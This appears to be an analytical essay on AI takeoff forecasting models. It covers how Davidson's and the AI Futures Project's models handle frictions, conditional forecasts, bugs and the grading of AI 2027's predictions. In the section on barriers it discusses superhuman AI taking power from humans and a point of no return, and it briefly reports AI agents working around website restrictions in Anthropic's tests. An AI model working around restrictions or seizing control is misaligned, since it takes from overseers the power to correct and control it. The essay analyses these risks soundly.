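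He expected the gains from expanding reinforcement learning to slow once it took up most of the computing power used for training. Anthropic's progress accelerated instead, though METR credited most of this to AI's help with research. In August 2026, Halstead mentioned another possibility, a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce faster progress than usual that year. The rumour presumably means that developers had not yet used all the gains available from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Such gains could speed up a takeoff without a fundamentally new method.

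### AI that removes barriers

AI that is much more capable than people might help organisations get through the approvals that delay its use. It could also remove the delays by taking power from humans, as Davidson notes in his summary for Open Philanthropy. He thinks the impact takeoff might then be faster than the capabilities takeoff.

Suppose AI becomes able to do every cognitive task in year 3, and employers would normally adopt it at a steady rate over the next 15 years. The impact takeoff, from AI doing 20% of the work to doing all of it, would last 12 years. If superhuman AI removed every barrier to adoption in year 4, AI would be doing only about 7% of the work by then. The entire impact takeoff would still be ahead, and it would last only as long as it took to make the necessary physical changes.

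None of the three models includes barriers that AI could remove, so removing them can't make the models predict a faster takeoff. But if someone has added a deployment lag to a model, removing barriers can cancel some or all of that lag. The effect is largest when adoption would otherwise have been slow.

The best objection is that control over people doesn't give an AI control over physical processes. An AI that seized power could ignore planning laws immediately, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set. Astral Codex Ten compares a superintelligence designing a starship to someone who takes the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if every Roman wanted to help, they would first need industries for coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips. A superintelligence might find shortcuts, such as robots that build better robots, but nobody knows how much time these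 would save.

A takeover could still matter long before it appeared in economic statistics. In his November 2026 post, Mowshowitz separates the arrival of particular AI abilities, their effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would pass that last point during 2027. Someone who measured takeoff only by economic growth could fail to notice when that happened.

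In 2026, AI agents got around some restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude worked around limits on real websites. These violations were small and unplanned, and none came close to removing a law or a regulator. Governments also added barriers in response to more capable AI. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities.

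## Upper bounds, conditional forecasts or biased predictions

Suppose a model without frictions predicts a takeoff of three years. If that result is an upper bound on speed, takeoff will last at least three years. If it is a conditional forecast, takeoff will last about three years provided nobody deliberately slows it down. If it is a biased prediction, the model errs in a known direction, so the reader can correct the result, for example by adding a year.

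The difference matters to a government that needs two years to prepare. It could wait for the first signs of takeoff if takeoff were certain to last at least three years, but not if three years were only the most likely length under certain conditions. The models are best read as conditional forecasts, although forecasters have not always made the conditions clear.

### Why the result isn't a minimum

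A model gives an upper bound on speed only if everything it leaves out would slow takeoff. Retraining delays and data shortages would slow it, but automated chip factories, research methods that need less computing power and sudden jumps in ability would speed it up. Each of the three main models leaves out at least one of the factors that would speed it up.

One could narrow the claim to takeoffs that use current methods, with no jumps and no robots building chip factories. The bound would then have to come from the fastest plausible inputs, because half of takeoffs would be faster than the median. One in ten of Davidson's simulations gave a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, and one in a hundred gave less than about four months, so the guaranteed minimum would be too short to help a government much.

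Even a friction can invalidate the bound if one measures AI's impact instead of its abilities. In the earlier example, the deployment lag fell from two years to six months, which halved the time between the two effects on the world from three years to 1.5.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters hadn't thought much about whether to include such slowdowns, and some had explicitly excluded them. When two of them gave different dates, they may partly have been answering different questions. They decided that from then on they would all forecast what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

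They thought this would be more informative than accounting for how likely various levels of slowdown are. That seems right for people deciding whether to support a pause, who need to know what would happen without one. It also means the modellers don't have to predict what Congress will do.

The main objection is that many readers will take the forecast as unconditional. The November update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its opening summary states the condition, but in brackets after the prediction, and someone who sees only the title won't learn of it.

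*AI 2027*, which drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, has been misread in a similar way. One of its writers suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Many people still treat the scenario as the team's central forecast.

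To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs two more numbers:

chance of the event = (chance of no slowdown × chance of the event without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of the event with one)

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65% if there is no slowdown. Suppose the chance is 50% without a substantial slowdown and 10% with one, and that such a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The unconditional chance is then 38%. The AI Futures Project leaves readers to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would lower the chance of reaching the milestone.

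The condition is also vague. In November the forecasters assumed no "substantial deliberate slowdown", which is weaker than the August condition of going as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 broke the August condition but hardly counts as a substantial slowdown. Suppose a forecaster expects Automated Coder in November 2027, developers pause for three months in total, and it arrives in February 2028. The forecaster can claim to have been right only if people agreed beforehand how to count the pauses.

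The condition covers only pauses and laws that people choose to impose. A shortage of data or a month spent waiting for an experiment limits what is technically feasible, so a model that leaves these out can be wrong even as a conditional forecast.

### How the modellers correct their results

Modellers don't simply report what their models produce. Davidson's corrections for frictions and sudden jumps hardly moved his median, but they made his range much wider:

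| Percentile | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The 90th percentile was about 16 times the 10th in the simulations, and about 67 times in his own estimate. He evidently treated the omissions more as a source of uncertainty than as a bias in one direction.

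Lifland adjusts his models' forecasts mainly to allow for mistakes he doesn't know about. The model he used for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to Automated Coder but somewhat harder. His own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model was missing something. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, so he again made his forecasts later than the new model's. He moved the 90th percentile for Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085.

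His colleagues corrected in the same direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo pushed the new model's dates back by a year and widened his range on both sides. In August 2026, Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident and cut its probability of Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

It is reasonable to expect unknown problems to cause delays, as they do in most large projects, but Lifland's evidence from 2025 has held up poorly. By November 2026 he and his colleagues all considered 2027 the likely year for Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder. If they are right, the old model's date of December 2028 was already too late, and his correction increased the error.

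Lifland also makes takeoff faster, mainly to allow for automated hardware research and production, even though he makes timelines longer. A reader who knew only that he considered the model "too optimistic" or "too pessimistic" could easily adjust the wrong number.

### Is the direction of the error known?

Davidson lists five main limitations of his model in the summary published by Open Philanthropy. Only two have a clear effect on the length of takeoff. Slow movement of workers to new tasks would make it longer, and jumps in ability would make it shorter. The effect of deployment lags depends on how one defines takeoff, and the effect of data depends on how quickly the supply can grow. Davidson also made what he calls "hacky assumptions" about investment instead of modelling companies' incentives, and he does not say which way this biases the results.

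A critic of Davidson's report thinks it is premature even to discuss the direction of the bias. Suppose a forecaster predicts how many meals people will eat next week by multiplying the number of children they have by a random number. The forecaster could add that the estimate will be too low if people are hungrier than usual and too high if they are poorer. These remarks would be useless, however sensible they sound, because the calculation has nothing to do with how people eat.

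The critic accepts that Davidson's work is far more valuable than that, but objects that his report argues at length for the value it gives each input without explaining why its equations should match how those inputs combine in the real world. Without such "bridging premises", a result shows only what happens in the model.

One example comes from the model's code. The user chooses how much computing power it takes to automate all tasks, and the gap between that amount and what it takes to automate 20%. The code then works out the requirement for easier tasks by itself:

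compute for 5% of tasks = compute for 20% of tasks ÷ gap^(2.5/7)

If a user raises Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks from 10^36 FLOP to 10^39 but leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32, the gap between the two grows from 10^4 to 10^7. The formula then lowers the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, although the user has learned nothing about easy tasks. As a result, AI in the model automates 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner, and investors start spending more at that point.

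The critic rewrote this part of the code so that the requirements for easy tasks no longer depended on the hardest ones. With the same inputs, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. The mechanism is in the model, so this error isn't an omission. The user also can't fix it by choosing a better input value.

The critic also disputes one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner. Widening the gap alone does produce this result. But whatever slows takeoff might also make AI harder to substitute for people in research and make companies unwilling to pay for AI that thinks for a long time. When the critic changed those settings too, takeoff was slower and full automation came later.

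The objection is strong against claims about a model's total bias, but weaker against claims about a single omission. For example, leaving out the time needed to retrain a model clearly made the AI Futures Model too fast in that respect. But nobody can add up the effects of dozens of omissions, some of them unknown, and be confident of the direction of the total bias.

### The date of full automation

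Takeoff models have a short track record, mostly on timelines. AI has not yet reached full automation or superintelligence, so nobody can compare a predicted takeoff length with the real one. Researchers can only check the models' inputs, the pace of progress so far, and how much forecasters have had to revise their predictions.

The Full Takeoff Model with Davidson's best-guess settings put full automation in about 2040, a little earlier than the median of his simulations. Another forecaster later updated two of its inputs with data up to late 2024. Epoch AI's figures implied that the effective compute behind the largest models was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original settings. The two updates moved the forecast for full automation to late 2034.

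The forecaster also estimated that the best systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If so, AI was further along than Davidson had assumed, and full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. Together, the two changes brought the forecast for full automation forward to late 2028. A more cautious version gave 2035, and an aggressive one gave 2026, which has already proved too early.

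The forecast for full automation therefore moved by about 12 years, almost entirely because of two inputs. By comparison, Davidson's allowance for frictions adds less than a year to a three-year takeoff. The forecaster admits that the 2.5% figure is hard to test, but the error in the growth rate is well documented.

Davidson took both his estimates of the computing power needed to train human-level AI and his slow rate of software progress from Bio Anchors, a model Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. Bio Anchors estimated the computing power needed by comparison with the human brain, then worked out when developers could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050.

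Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's premises as impressively correct and her conclusion as 20 years too late. The reply *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the method. It points out that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI is the hard part of the problem, and that she got it seriously wrong.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so the "20 years" is the difference between the forecast and what people now expect. But the reply is right about errors in inputs. If nobody can reliably measure the most important number in a model, a wrong value is partly a flaw in the model, because the model depends on that number. The AI Futures Project responded by using trends in AI capabilities instead of comparisons with the brain.

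### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains detailed predictions for each stage. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, with more data, and in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

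The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but it reached only 74.5%. AI's effect on the speed of software research was even further behind, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated it at the start. One critic read the grades as showing that this effect was at only 17% of the prediction, while measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average.

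One grade depended on a mistake in a graph. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace in the team's published curve, but that curve was wrong. Compared with a typical run of the actual model, it was growing at 104% of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027* depicts the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence as taking place during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. An error of this size would be modest for a scenario that includes few sources of delay, but most of the period it describes is still in the future.

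Other forecasters also erred in both directions. In a separate survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. They also predicted that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would be only about half of what it turned out to be. Neither error is much evidence of how long takeoff will last.

### Bugs and missing brakes

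The model behind *AI 2027* had faults that its grades don't reveal. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined its code and objected to the curve it used for the length of tasks AI can do. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1

This total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI would be able to do tasks of any length within 45 months, whatever task length it started from. When someone tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

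titotal found little support for the figure of 10%, and noted that the simulations treated it as certain even though the results depended heavily on it. The range of dates therefore looked more thorough than it was. titotal advised people to make plans that would work even if the forecasts were badly wrong.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the modellers never told anyone to trust the model completely. It argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. This is a fair defence of building models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the curve, because a bad model can make a guess look better founded than it is. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and changed the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

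The replacement, released in December 2025, gave later dates by three to five years. With Lifland's settings, the median case for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for several reasons:

| Change | Effect on the date | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how coding ability improves | About 1 year later | Inputs |
| Slower projected growth of computing power and staff | About 1 year later | Inputs |
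| Experiment compute added | About 1 year later | Omission |
| Less help from AI before it can automate all coding | About 2 years later | Omission, choice of curve and a bug |

The last row combines two faults. The old model left out that software research gets harder as easy improvements run out, so if AI doubled the speed of research in the model, software would improve twice as fast forever. The model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to full coding automation. About half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of curve.

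This is the best evidence that models predict too fast a takeoff when they leave out limits on progress. Adding two real limits, experiment compute and diminishing returns, moved the forecast one to three years later. But the other changes shifted it by about as much.

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder then moved earlier in the first months of 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements of coding ability, rather than any new mechanism, led the forecasters to estimate that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take people one year instead of three, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

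### What the November surprise means

The largest known error was an underestimate of AI progress, whereas leaving out factors that slow progress would cause overestimates. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speedup inferred from METR's study. That speedup put AI five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Nine months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put overall progress at 65% of the scenario's pace.

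Outdated inputs may explain part of the error. Halstead had noted in August that the model's projections of spending and staff dated from the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more investment. The measurement may also be wrong. If Tadepalli is right that extra experiment compute caused much of the measured effect, AI's contribution was closer to 1.4, which would have been less surprising.

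Lifland and colleagues got their median of February 2027 for Superhuman AI Researcher by keeping only the simulations that matched the speedup. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because AI's effect was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they had kept. Their simpler methods, which don't need the full model, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

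Filtering works if the model's equations are right and its inputs were uncertain. But a result that the model considered very unlikely is also a reason to doubt the equations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 90% sure of the model's structure. The model gave the result a 4% chance, and some unknown better model would have given it 20%. The forecaster's confidence in the structure should then fall to

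(0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 64%

The surviving simulations can't represent this doubt because they all use the same equations. The forecasters were right to consult other methods, though several of those also extrapolate from METR's findings.

Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted. He puts the chance of Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. Small differences in the rate of acceleration can produce very different dates, so he advises against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027.

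Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, provides evidence on the other side by comparing forecasts of task length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's benchmark overestimated the length of tasks AI could do by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The *AI 2027* figures were too high by a factor of more than 110 at both companies.

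If task length doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean that real work lags the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam found that the gap at OpenAI had grown between June and October, so the true lag could be longer. AI can speed up research a great deal without completing long projects alone, so this doesn't contradict METR. But it weakens forecasts that assume AI can replace researchers once it passes a certain benchmark.

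Davidson, whose model had put full automation around 2040, also revised his views in November. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates evidence about when AI will automate its own research from evidence about what happens next. AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected, and he considers this a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner.

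Davidson changed his mind less about whether progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Better AI had added much more research labour than he expected, but Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence only against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test his more moderate view that a shortage of compute might limit progress to several times today's pace. He thinks an accelerating takeoff is more likely than he used to, but he is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project and says it "could still go either way".
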